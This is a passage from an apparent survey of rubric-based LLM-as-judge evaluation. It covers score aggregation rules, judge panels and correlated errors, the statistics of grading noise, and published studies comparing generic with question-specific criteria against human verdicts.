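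**A minimum number of items.** Zheng and colleagues use a threshold for the 30 equally weighted items in ClinConsensus. An answer that meets $h$ items earns

$$\frac{\max(0,\; h-9)}{21}$$

An answer that meets nine of the thirty items scores 0, one that meets ten scores 0.05, one that meets fifteen scores 0.29, and one that meets all thirty scores 1. A simple pass mark of ten would give the last three answers the same grade. The threshold of ten is the rounded average number of items that the physicians' own answers met. Their median was nine, so at least half of the physicians' answers would score 0.

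The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of items but scored only 32.9% under this rule, and the ten other models had gaps of similar size. Most of the gap comes from the formula. If every GPT-5.2 answer had met exactly 52.1% of its items, well above the threshold, the score would still have been 31.6%. Zheng and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a sign that many answers earn scattered points without reaching the threshold. The rule did not change the ranking of the 11 models.

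The count of near misses is better evidence. About 9% of all answers met eight or nine items and so received no credit, and most of the items they missed were specific to the case. Even so, the rule doesn't make any particular item essential, so an answer that omits an urgent warning can pass by meeting ten other items.

**All-or-nothing passing.** A spreadsheet that a company will use without checking may have to be entirely right. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of work on professional spreadsheets, ranks models by the share of attempts that meet every item. Many items are conditional, such as one that checks each tenancy's details only if the answer lists any tenancies. An empty answer would pass a rubric made up only of such items, so every rubric also has at least one item that requires actual content.

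Other benchmarks set the pass mark a little lower. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests everyday digital tasks, an attempt passes if it earns 85% of the points and no component scores below 3. At that cutoff 31.7% of all attempts passed, but 53.9% would have passed at 75% and only 7.4% at 95%, so a pass rate means little without its cutoff. The ranking of the systems changed much less, at least for cutoffs between 75% and 90%. But one system ranked seventeenth by average score and eighth by pass rate, because it did some tasks well and others badly.

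A judge can read the whole rubric and give the answer one overall rating. *Rubrics as Rewards* calls this "implicit aggregation" and compares it with the weighted sum, which it calls "explicit aggregation". Its judge sees each item labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and rates the answer from 1 to 10. Models trained on these ratings did best overall. The paper describes fixed weights as more transparent but brittle. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rating answers against the whole checklist at once also recovered nearly 40% of the loss on the physician criteria, slightly more than grouping did.

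A judge that rates the whole answer can recognise that blaming resonance ruins an explanation of the collapse, even if the rest of the answer is right. But nobody can recalculate the rating from the item verdicts, and two judges may disagree about how much the mistake matters, which is the problem that separate items were meant to solve. Both papers also compare the methods mainly by how well models performed after training, and a rating can be a useful training reward without being an accurate grade.

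### Votes from several judges

A panel of judges can vote on each item before the code adds the points. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test how models respond to dangerous requests in English and Korean. Each item describes harmful content and has a weight from 1 to 3. Three judges vote on each item, and the majority decides. The score is the weighted share of items that the answer contains, so a higher score is worse. A panel with an even number of judges needs a rule for ties. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into tests, a tied item fails.

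Averaging the judges' scores gives different results from voting. Suppose two of three judges give the terse answer credit for explaining flutter. It gets all 5 points under voting and 3.3 under averaging. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, averages three runs of the same judge and counts a task as complete only if it scores at least 99.9 out of 100. If one run rejects a yes-or-no item worth a single point, the average falls from 100 to 99.7 and the task fails. A cutoff this strict almost requires the three runs to be unanimous.

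If judges made mistakes independently, voting would help a great deal. When each of three judges is wrong 15% of the time, the probability that at least two are wrong is

$$3(0.15)^2(0.85) + (0.15)^3 \approx 0.06$$

Lee and colleagues found a far smaller gain. They tried all 2,024 possible panels of three from 24 judge configurations and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. The best panel had an F1 of 0.831, against 0.824 for the best single judge, Claude Opus 4.5. This gain may be partly luck, since choosing the best of 2,024 panels favours one that happens to suit the test data. The panel did give verdicts on every item, whereas Claude declined to grade many of the dangerous answers and gave verdicts on only 77% of the items. But another single judge, o4-mini, also covered every item, with an F1 of 0.823.

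Panels gain so little because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This resembles checking whether an answer states what an item requires. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\phi$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

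$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset the panel did worse than its best member, with 77.7% against 84.2%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for judges choosing between pairs of answers, where ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

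Rao and Callison-Burch tested panels of model judges on 80 chatbot conversations, using both yes-or-no items and scales. Running Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly and taking the majority verdict raised its accuracy by at most 1.1 points, and doing the same with GPT-5.4-nano lowered its accuracy by 2 to 4 points. A panel of three different models scored 57.1%, while Gemini alone scored 60.4%, because two weaker judges could outvote a stronger one. They ran each setup only once, and a language model wrote most of the reference labels, so the small differences may be noise.

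Besides majority voting, Autorubric can count an item as met if any judge says it is, or only if all do. For a dangerous fault, it may be sensible to record the fault if even one judge reports it. With three independent judges that are each wrong 15% of the time, a real fault would then be missed only 0.3% of the time, but the panel would also report the fault in 39% of the answers that don't have it.

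### Verdicts that the judge can't give

Some items are impossible to grade from the material the judge has. Suppose the terse answer adds "for the wind speed, see the attached chart", and the judge can't open the chart. A forced verdict would be a guess, so Autorubric lets the judge return "cannot assess". The user then chooses how this affects the score:

- Skipping the item removes its 2 points from the denominator, and the answer scores 8/10, or 0.80.
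- Counting it as zero leaves the answer at 8/12, or 0.67.
- Giving half credit makes it 9/12, or 0.75.

Skipping an item amounts to assuming that the answer would have done as well on it as on the rest. That is reasonable when the grading system lost the chart, but too generous when the answer was vague. Rao and Callison-Burch also offer the option of counting the item as failed, although they skipped such items in most of their tests.

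Sometimes the program also can't read a judge's reply. Zheng and colleagues count these replies as "not met", which is strict in ClinConsensus because it has no negative items. In a rubric with negative items, the same default would be lenient on those items, because "not met" would mean that the answer avoided the fault.

A grading system can also account for doubt by replacing the verdict with the judge's probability that the answer meets the item. In principle, a probability of 60% would then earn 60% of the item's points. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the result differs little from a yes-or-no verdict.

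### How wrong verdicts change the score

Suppose a rubric has $n$ items of equal weight and an answer truly meets a share $p$ of them. The judge gets each verdict wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. It marks an item that the answer meets as "met" with probability $1-e$, and an item that the answer misses as "met" with probability $e$. The average score is therefore

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p + e(1-2p)$$

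Each verdict has a variance of $e(1-e)$, so the variance of the score is

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{n}$$

With 10 items, an error rate of 15% and a true score of 0.80, the average score is 0.80 − 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.71. The standard deviation is √(0.1275/10) ≈ 0.11, so the answer will often score anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

The errors pull scores towards 0.5, because a good answer has more correct items that the judge can wrongly mark as missing than missing items it can wrongly mark as correct. A true score of 0.20 would become 0.29 on average. The average gap between two answers' scores is multiplied by $1-2e$, here 0.7. If two answers have true scores of 0.80 and 0.60, the judge will score the worse one higher about 11% of the time and tie them about 16% of the time.

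Unequal weights add noise because the score depends more on the heaviest items. The Tacoma rubric has only five items, and an error on flutter or resonance changes the score a lot. With the same 15% error rate, the standard deviation of its score is about 0.23, compared with 0.16 for five equally weighted items.

All-or-nothing passing is even more sensitive to judge errors. An answer that meets all 10 items passes only if the judge gets every verdict right, which happens with probability $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. With an error rate of 5%, the same answer would still fail about 40% of the time.

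These figures assume that the judge's mistakes on one answer are unrelated, which is unlikely. A lenient judge gives too much credit on several items, and a judge that misreads the sentence on flutter may get both the flutter item and the energy item wrong. To allow for this, count wrongly giving credit as a positive error and wrongly withholding it as a negative one. If these signed errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ between items, the variance becomes

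$$\frac{e(1-e)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The correction has the same form as Kohli's formula for judges. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation for 10 items rises from 0.11 to about 0.22, and the 10 items are worth only 2.7 independent ones. Longer rubrics then help less than they seem to:

| Items | Standard deviation, independent errors | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.3 |
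|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 |

Adding questions reduces random error in the average score more than adding items does, provided the errors on different questions are unrelated. Over 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 0.22 per answer shrinks to 0.007 for the average. Adding questions doesn't reduce the pull towards 0.5, so a model that deserves 0.80 still gets about 0.71. As with a uniformly harsh judge, this has little effect on comparisons between two models if the judge makes mistakes equally often on both.

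If the error rate $e$ is known, the average can be corrected by subtracting $e$ and then dividing by $1-2e$, which turns 0.71 back into 0.80. Real judges may wrongly give credit and wrongly withhold it at different rates, and the correction then needs both rates. Estimating them requires human verdicts on the same items.

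## Do judges agree with humans more when criteria fit the question?

Several studies have tested this directly by having a judge grade the same answers under general criteria and again under criteria written for each question, then comparing both sets of grades with human ones. In most of them, the judge agreed with people more when the criteria fit the question, but the gains ranged from none to very large. The studies also changed other things along with the criteria, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the fit.

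### From 37% to 94% agreement

The largest gain comes from a test of whether language models keep track of long conversations. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, collected 273 conversations with an average length of about 1,200 words. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. A good reply has to avoid nuts, although the last message doesn't mention the allergy. For each conversation, a human writer supplied one yes-or-no question that a judge could answer from the final reply alone. Here it was whether any of the recipes contains nuts. (The paper says that "yes" means a pass, but in this example it would mean a fail, so the item is worded backwards.)

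People graded the replies of six models, and GPT-4o then graded the same replies in two ways. In one, it read the whole conversation and received pass-or-fail criteria for that type of problem. In the other, it answered the question written for the conversation. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human ones:

| What the reply had to do | Criteria for the type of problem | Question written for the conversation |
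|---|---|---|
| Follow an instruction from the first message | 44.4 | 92.3 |
| Use facts the user mentioned earlier | 37.5 | 94.6 |
| Edit the right version of a text | 31.8 | 94.9 |
| Stay consistent with the model's earlier replies | 31.1 | 94.1 |
| Overall | 37.3 | 94.0 |

GPT-4o's 37% agreement with the human graders is worse than a coin toss, probably because the judge was lenient and most of the replies were bad. The humans passed only about 23% of the replies, partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which at least three of the six models failed. A judge that failed every reply would have agreed with the humans 77% of the time. To agree only 37% of the time, GPT-4o must have passed at least half of the replies that the humans failed. If it passed all the good replies, it also passed about 82% of the bad ones. With those pass rates, it would have agreed with the humans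 about 81% of the time on a set in which 77% of the replies were good.

Kappa is a fairer measure of the gain because it corrects for chance agreement. The published pass rates imply a kappa of about 0.83 with the specific question and at most about 0.09 without it. The judge's agreement with humans therefore rose from almost none beyond chance to very good.

It is less clear that the improvement came from the fit of the criteria. Human graders passed only about 12% of GPT-4o's own replies, so as a judge it often had to assess something it could not do itself. The specific question removed that difficulty, because a person had already read the conversation and worked out that the allergy was what mattered. The judge also no longer had to read the conversation. The researchers released only conversations whose question current models could judge and kept the harder ones private, so the 94%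 agreement is partly a result of how they chose the conversations.

### Criteria that are only partly specific

If agreement depends on fit, domain-level criteria should do better than generic ones and worse than instance-level ones. Kim and colleagues tested this on BiGGen Bench by comparing human scores for 3,236 answers with scores from two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and an open model trained on feedback from GPT-4. The generic criteria came from MT-Bench, the domain-level ones from FLASK (an earlier project that grades answers on 12 skills), and the instance-level ones from BiGGen Bench itself.

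Both judges' scores correlated most strongly with human scores when the judges used instance-level criteria. The open model with instance-level criteria agreed with people more than GPT-4 Turbo did with generic ones. The correlations were still only moderate, averaging 0.62 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.58 for the open model across nine abilities. They were weaker for reasoning about what other people think, at 0.48 and 0.44.

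Surprisingly, domain-level criteria did worse than generic ones with both judges. FLASK's developers chose their 12 skills and then matched them to suitable questions. Kim and colleagues wrote their questions first, to test particular abilities, and suggest that FLASK's criteria therefore fitted less well. This makes sense, because precise criteria that measure the wrong quality can be worse than vague ones. A judge told to score readability has no reason to check whether an answer predicts that Emma will persuade Max not to break the castle, whereas a judge asked about helpfulness may check it.

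Shared criteria did better where they came from the same source as the questions. HealthBench's developers wrote 37 criteria that many questions share, in addition to the five qualities that label its items. Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen judges of several sizes pick the better of two answers to HealthBench questions, using either no rubric, the five qualities, the 37 shared criteria or the physicians' items for the question. The judges picked the better answer most often with the physicians' items, and more often with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric.

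The broad criteria often failed because both answers met them and so tied. This is a real weakness, but it is partly due to the scoring, since five yes-or-no verdicts allow fewer different totals than a dozen weighted ones, whatever the criteria are about.

The choice of bad answers also favoured the specific items. As in the researchers' test of generated rubrics, these answers followed rubrics for unrelated questions, so they could be accurate and well presented but meet nearly none of the right rubric's criteria. No person compared the two answers, because the researchers treated the physicians' answers as better. The experiment therefore shows that specific items help a judge notice when an answer misses the question, but provides little evidence about whether they help it agree with people when both answers are plausible.

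### Student code, where the gain depended on the exam

In *Rubric Is All You Need*, Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison on two kinds of programming exercise and got different results. One set had 150 solutions to 25 algorithm problems from a practice website. The other had 80 students' answers to one exam question in object-oriented programming, a style that organises code around objects such as "player" or "team". Pairs of senior students graded all the code against steps written for each problem.

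A panel of language models then graded the same code in two ways, once on a general scale from 0 to 4 and once with the problem's own marking steps. The table compares the panel's marks with the human marks:

| | Algorithm problems: general scale | Algorithm problems: marking steps | Exam question: general scale | Exam question: marking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0.562 | 0.825 | 0.904 | 0.900 |
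| Cohen's kappa, with marks sorted into five bands | 0.156 | 0.646 | 0.512 | 0.545 |

The marking steps made a big difference on the algorithm problems and almost none on the exam question. Pathak and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model solution, which the panel received in both conditions. The exam gave students a template with seven gaps to fill in, and their code tended to look like the professor's, so the panel could mark it by comparison without the marking steps.

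Algorithm problems have several good solutions. In one problem, students must check whether two words are anagrams. They can count the letters in one table, count them in two tables, or sort the letters of both words and compare the results. The marking scheme lists all three methods and gives marks for the steps of each, but the model solution shows only one. A judge without the scheme may mark down a student who sorted the letters, just as a judge with a single reference answer may penalise a good answer for being different.

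On these problems, the panel also had a model identify which of the listed routes the student had taken before grading with the marking steps. This extra step may also have contributed to the gain, although it requires a list of routes.

The lack of a gain on the exam question may have other causes. A correlation of 0.90 leaves little room for improvement. The researchers also chose 20 answers from each of four score ranges, from nearly empty to nearly perfect, and a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to reach. All 80 answers were to one question, so another exam might have given a different result.

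On the algorithm problems, the panel may have disagreed with the human graders partly because it was answering a different question, not because it made mistakes. For each problem, the researchers chose three correct solutions, one wrong one, one that was too slow and one that did not compile. The human graders used the marking steps, and a program that does not compile can still earn marks for most of them. A judge asked only how good the program is could reasonably give it a low mark because it doesn't run, and would then seem inaccurate.

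A fixed scheme for grading any program, which gave set shares of the marks for format, speed, memory use and correctness, agreed with the human marks less than the panel's general scale did. Its correlation with them was 0.470 on the algorithm problems and 0.844 on the exam question. This is weak evidence because the scheme was not applied by a panel of models, as the general scale was, but it resembles the result on BiGGen Bench. Memory use is a criterion specific to programming, but marking it does not help a judge agree with graders who gave no marks for it.

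### Checklists written from the question alone

In all the comparisons so far, the specific criteria came from people who knew what a good answer contained. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested criteria that a model wrote from the question alone. GPT-4o wrote checklists of yes-or-no items in six ways, varying the length, the amount of detail and whether it revised its draft. Eight judges, GPT-4o itself and seven smaller open models, then graded answers with and without the checklists.

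Each judge graded every case ten times. The researchers also tried using a checklist only for cases where a judge's ten verdicts differed, on the theory that a checklist is needed only when the judge is uncertain.

One task was to choose the better of two answers, using a dataset in which human annotators agree with each other more than 90% of the time. Six of the eight judges did worst on this task with no checklist. Using checklists only for unsure cases brought a statistically significant gain in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. GPT-4o improved with all six types, while four of the smaller judges did not improve significantly with any.

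In the other task, judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, using the 250 expert-graded answers in InfoBench. Using checklists selectively brought no significant gain in any of the 48 combinations. Grading without a checklist was neither the best nor the worst option for any judge, so a checklist could help or harm depending on how GPT-4o had written it. Huynh and colleagues also report a result on instruction following that counts against question-specific criteria.

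Disagreement between the human experts may explain part of the difference between the two tasks. The InfoBench experts' scores correlated at only 0.35 on the easier half of the tasks and 0.52 on the harder half. When experts differ this much, even an excellent judge cannot match them closely, and a modest improvement is hard to detect in 250 answers.

Some checklists also included criteria that did not matter to the experts. In one task, a user asks which programming language a line of code is in. The experts gave the answer 5 out of 5, and so did a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, without a checklist. The judge gave a lower score when it used the checklist, which included whether the response identified the "printf" function as characteristic of C and recognised the syntax as typical of similar languages. An answer can correctly name C without doing either.

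Furuhashi and colleagues examined the items that reduced agreement the most and considered more than 85% of them reasonable. Most of these reasonable items matched items that people had written for the same tasks. The researchers see this as a sign that the human scores were inconsistent. That may be right, but the "printf" example suggests another explanation. An item can describe a good feature of an answer that has little to do with how good the answer is overall. If a judge treats that feature as a requirement, agreement will fall even when the experts are perfectly consistent.

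### Is it the fit or the information?

An instance-level rubric specifies what the judge should look for and usually includes the answer. For example, the item on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge directs the judge to the wind speed and gives the figure, about 40 miles per hour. If judges agree with humans more when using such a rubric, either the direction or the answer could be the reason.

Information alone can help. In the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, the judges had no list of criteria, but a reference answer greatly improved their agreement with experts. In *MultiChallenge*, the specific question put a fact from early in the conversation, the nut allergy, into the grading prompt. A judge with only general criteria might have improved almost as much if its prompt had included that fact.

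Yu and colleagues come closest to separating the two. Besides the general five-level scale, the question-only checklist and the points drawn from a reference answer, they tested a general three-level scale on which the judge compared the whole answer with the reference. Their four methods can therefore be arranged by whether the criteria fitted the question and whether the judge had the reference answer's content. These are the average Spearman correlations with the quality ranking over all ten datasets, calculated from the published figures:

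| | Without the reference answer | With the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| General scale | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Criteria for the question | 0.23 | 0.58 |

Neither question-specific criteria nor the reference answer helped by itself. Criteria written for the question lowered agreement with humans when they contained no new information. Adding the reference answer to a general scale made no difference on average. It raised agreement on three datasets, lowered it on six and left it unchanged on one. Combining the two produced much higher agreement than either alone, and it beat the general scale with the reference on all ten datasets. This suggests that a judge of long answers benefits from the reference's content mainly when someone has already divided it into points to check.

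If that is right, it would also reconcile these results with those of Krumdick and colleagues. Their judges only had to decide whether an answer was correct, which is easier than comparing two long texts that differ in many ways, and a reference with an unambiguous result is enough for that decision.

However, the four methods differ in other ways. A three-level scale gives many answers the same score, which lowers its correlation with any ranking, whereas the points are weighted and allow partial credit. GPT-4o also wrote the points, graded the answers and produced the quality ranking, so the points may reflect what GPT-4o tends to rate highly. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the rankings and agreed with more than 85% of them, which is reassuring but doesn't test the methods against human grades.

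For one of their six checklist types, Furuhashi and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider the expected answer when writing items. For a calculus question, an ordinary item was whether the response applied the right rule, while an item of this type was whether it reached 4x + 5. This provides another small test of whether checklists help mainly by supplying information. If they do, this type should have worked best. It did for GPT-4o on both tasks, but for only one other judge on each.

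This may be because few of the tasks had an expected answer. The researchers classified 43 of the 50 InfoBench tasks as open, meaning that good responses can differ widely. A checklist for making an email more professional can't include an expected answer like 4x + 5. Specific items for such tasks mostly restate the request, which the judge can already read.

### Is it agreement about quality or about instructions?

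Pathak and colleagues gave the judges exactly the same marking steps as the human graders. This is sensible for an exam, where the professor's scheme decides what earns marks. But sharing the steps can raise agreement without making the grading better. Two people who count the commas in an essay will agree more closely than two people who assess its punctuation, and this does not show that counting commas is a better way to assess punctuation.

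Shared headings also raised agreement among judges in Song and colleagues' experiment, but there was no evidence that the grades were better. When human graders use the same rubric, their agreement with the judge can likewise rise because they share criteria, even if the grades are no better.

This kind of comparison is also unfair to the general criteria. The specific criteria give the judge the scheme that the human graders followed, while the general criteria leave the judge to infer it. Higher agreement therefore shows that the judge can apply the scheme, but not that its grades are closer to an expert's opinion of the answer formed without one.

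Showing that requires human grades from people who did not use the rubric. Furuhashi and colleagues' comparison meets this condition because GPT-4o wrote the checklists long after people had graded the answers. The gains were small and inconsistent, but those checklists added little information, so they are a poor test of what a good rubric could do.

RubricBench is a better test because its rubric writers never saw the answers, so they could not have fitted the items to the preferred ones. Judges matched the human preferences far more often with these rubrics than without them. This is the best evidence here that a well-informed rubric can bring a judge closer to human opinion, and not just closer to a shared set of instructions. The size of the gain is less reliable because of how the researchers chose the answer pairs. The result also doesn't show whether the gain came from the criteria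 fitting the question or from the information they contained, since the rubric writers put both into their items.

### Would newer judges show the same gains?

Most of the judges in these studies, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 or before. A newer model could keep track of the allergy in the restaurant conversation by itself, so the 37% in *MultiChallenge* would presumably be much higher today.

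Some evidence comes from newer models. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon et al., 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GLM 5 graded 1,200 student answers to 16 command-line exercises. Each model graded the answers once with a minimal prompt and once with a rubric. Three instructors had independently graded the same answers.

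The rubric consistently improved the models' agreement with the instructors, and it mattered more than the choice of model. Gemini with the rubric had the highest agreement, with an intraclass correlation of 0.89. Agreement was lower on exercises that combined several commands or affected the whole system. Rubrics therefore still help better judges, even on material that these models know well.

But this does not test fit, because the minimal prompt gave the models very little guidance and the rubric included general criteria that applied to every exercise. The instructors also graded with a detailed rubric, which they had refined over several years around common student errors, so shared instructions could again explain some of the agreement. The answers were short commands, which give graders far less to disagree about than a page of medical advice.

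Better judges should need fewer of the facts in a rubric, but they should still need the examiner's decisions about what counts. A study that reports only the total gain from using a rubric cannot test this, because a small gain with a new judge could mean either that the judge already knew the facts or that the rubric's priorities were not useful.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

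A better experiment would vary the fit and the information independently and collect human grades both with and without the rubric. Suppose it used 200 questions that call for long answers, with four answers to each. The answers should range from poor to excellent, so that a judge couldn't do well just by being lenient or harsh.

Each judge would grade every answer under five conditions, shown here for the question about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge:

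| Condition | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| General criteria | A scale for accuracy and completeness |
| General criteria with facts | The same scale and an article on the collapse |
| Specific criteria without answers | "Identifies the cause of the collapse"; "Gives the wind speed" |
| Specific criteria with answers | "Identifies torsional flutter as the cause"; "Gives the wind speed as about 40 miles per hour" |
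| Irrelevant additions | The general scale and extra text as long as the specific rubric |

The article would have to contain every fact in the specific rubric, plus others that the rubric leaves out, such as the date of the collapse and the length of the bridge. A list of only the rubric's facts would indicate what to check, so it would give the judge criteria that fit the question as well as the information.

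Comparing general criteria with and without the article would then measure how much the information helps the judge. Comparing the general criteria with specific criteria that omit the answers would show how much it helps to know what to look for. The most interesting comparison is between general criteria with the article and the full rubric. The judge has the same relevant facts in both cases, so any gain from the rubric must come from selecting those facts and turning them into items.

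The irrelevant additions check whether any longer, more detailed prompt changes the judge's behaviour. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of how clarifying a rubric affects judges, used such a control by comparing the clarified rubric with one that had random clauses added. The study also registered its main comparisons in advance, which would be useful here too because five conditions and several judges give many chances to find a gain by luck.

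All five conditions should end with the same kind of overall score. Otherwise a rubric with 12 items might do better than a five-level scale only because it produces fewer ties. The judge could record its item verdicts first and then give the score. The researchers could separately test adding up the points.

Three experts would grade the answers using the specific rubric, and three others would grade them by their own judgment without seeing it. If the full rubric improved the judge's agreement with only the first group, the likely explanation would be that the judge and those experts were following the same instructions. If it also improved agreement with the second group, the rubric would include something experts value without being told to.

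The experts without a rubric would probably agree less with each other, which would limit how closely any judge could match them. So the study should report how often the experts in each group agree with each other, alongside how often the judge agrees with them. It should also group answers by question when calculating margins of error, since a badly written rubric affects all four answers to its question.

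The judges should include an older model and the strongest ones available. Each judge would also answer the questions itself, and experts would grade those answers, as in the study by Krumdick and colleagues. If the article helped judges only on questions they could not answer, but the specific criteria also helped on questions they could answer, the rubric would be worth writing even for judges that know the subject.

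In the experiment, six experts would each grade 800 answers. At five minutes per answer, that would take 400 hours, not counting the time needed to write the rubrics. But the 20 clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* spent more than twice as long on writing rubrics alone. If a general scale and a good article worked as well as the full rubric, developers could give those to their judges instead and save most of the time spent writing rubrics.

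## How often do judges and experts agree on a single item?

An experiment like that would compare overall scores, but the reliability of a rubric score depends on the judge's verdicts on individual items. Developers therefore usually validate a judge by comparing a sample of its verdicts with human ones. Published kappas range from about 0.4 to almost 0.9, and much of the difference comes from the items and the human graders rather than the judges.

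### HealthBench's judge and its physicians

The largest of these tests used HealthBench. For this benchmark, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether a response met a criterion, with two physicians grading most cases. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. In October 2026 Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on a random 3,000 of the physicians' gradings. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 and physicians compared with each other scored 0.681, so the judge agreed with a physician slightly more than another physician did. Because the repeat used the same data, it confirms the original calculation but doesn't show whether the result holds for new items.

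It is easier to compare these figures with other studies after converting them to kappa. If two graders mark the same share of items as met, then

$$\kappa = 2F - 1$$

where $F$ is the macro F1. The physicians' kappa with each other is therefore about 0.36. GPT-4.1's is about 0.42, provided that it marked about as many items "met" as the physicians did.

HealthBench's validation covers only 34 criteria, which many conversations share, on matters such as asking for missing context or referring emergencies. (Dhole and Agichtein count 37.) *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that the full benchmark uses these shared criteria 8,053 times, compared with 49,184 items each written for a single conversation. The validation therefore did not directly test the judge on the single-conversation items, which make up 86% of the items it grades.

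The conversation-specific items may well be easier. Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify the requirements in the shared criteria, and the models labeled about 70% as matters of judgment rather than fact or procedure. A conversation-specific item such as "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" leaves less to judgment.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, has a validation set of 997 items for 77 cases, or about 13 per case. HealthBench uses its shared criteria fewer than two times per conversation, so most of these items are probably specific to the case. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items they both saw in identical wording, with a kappa of 0.51. Writing items for each case evidently doesn't remove disagreement between experts. All the judges tested gave lower scores than the physicians did.

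That study also checked English-language judges on 52 cases from HealthBench's original validation. The judges' F1 against physicians was about 0.67, compared with 0.73 between physicians. Agnoli and colleagues found the opposite order on a much larger sample. Judges probably agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree among themselves on these criteria. Newer models haven't clearly changed this. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a majority vote of five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, had a macro F1 of 0.62 to 0.69 depending on the rubric's wording, though the judges ran with little or no reasoning.

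### Results from other fields

The highest agreement comes from *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of spoken conversations. People talked to a voice model until it made a clear mistake, such as forgetting a correction the speaker had made mid-sentence, and then wrote yes-or-no items for the reply that had gone wrong. They left out general requirements and split the ideal reply into separate points. When a speaker says "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six", an item can check for the number six.

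Human annotators graded replies by two models on 1,712 of these items. Six judges graded the same replies, and their kappas with the annotators ranged from 0.765 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.873 for o4 Mini. The writers built each conversation around a mistake they could point to, so the items probably had clearer answers than items about, for example, the quality of medical advice. The high agreement is good evidence that judges can apply such items, but agreement may be lower in subjects where experts dispute what counts as a mistake.

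*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses items about steps in solving mathematics problems, such as one requiring the solution to expand a product correctly to $xy + 2 + \frac{1}{xy}$. A fairly small judge, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with human verdicts on 89.3% of 664 items, a kappa of 0.76. It was less reliable at identifying which step of the solution an item referred to, with 80.7% agreement. Two of the paper's authors supplied the human verdicts, so they knew what the items were supposed to mean, whereas an outside mathematician might have had to guess.

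Agreement was lower on professional work. *Rubricon* tested four judges on more than 3,400 expert verdicts from ProfBench, where experts had graded answers against expert-written items. The kappas were all between 0.55 and 0.59, so replacing one strong judge with another made almost no difference. On legal tasks, the judge in *LexRubric* agreed with three experts 79.4% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.59. Agreement in *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, falls in between. Its judge had kappas of 0.69 and 0.64 with two reviewers and was slightly too lenient.

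| | Verdicts compared | Judge | Who supplied the human verdicts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosai and colleagues | 1,712 | o4 Mini | Annotators | 0.87 |
| Xie and colleagues | 664 | GPT-OSS-20B | Two of the authors | 0.76 |
| *BLUEX v2* | 200 | Sabiá | Two reviewers | 0.69 and 0.64 |
| *LexRubric* | Items for 50 tasks | Qwen3.6-27B | Three legal experts | 0.59 |
| *Rubricon* | Over 3,400 | GPT-5 mini | ProfBench's experts | 0.58 |
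| HealthBench, from Borgohain and Mariathas | 60,896 | GPT-4.1 | 186 physicians | About 0.42, converted from macro F1 |

Two of these studies also had the judge grade the same answers repeatedly. GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of ProfBench items across eight runs, and GPT-OSS-20B's repeated verdicts on mathematics matched 98.3% of the time. But GPT-5 mini's kappa with the experts was only 0.58, so most of its disagreements with them recurred from run to run, and voting across repeated runs would correct few of them.

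### A test made of disputed items

A random sample contains many easy items, and a judge can do well on them without being able to handle the difficult ones. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, therefore built a benchmark from items on which judges disagree. They started with 20,685 items that people had written or checked, for instructions from existing benchmarks, and had a language model respond to each instruction. They then filtered the items in three steps:

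1. Four judges graded each response against its whole list of items. The researchers discarded every item on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges graded each remaining item separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the item went into the "easy" set with their verdict as its label.
3. Two further models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts on the rest. If these two agreed, the item went into the "hard" set. Otherwise the researchers dropped it.

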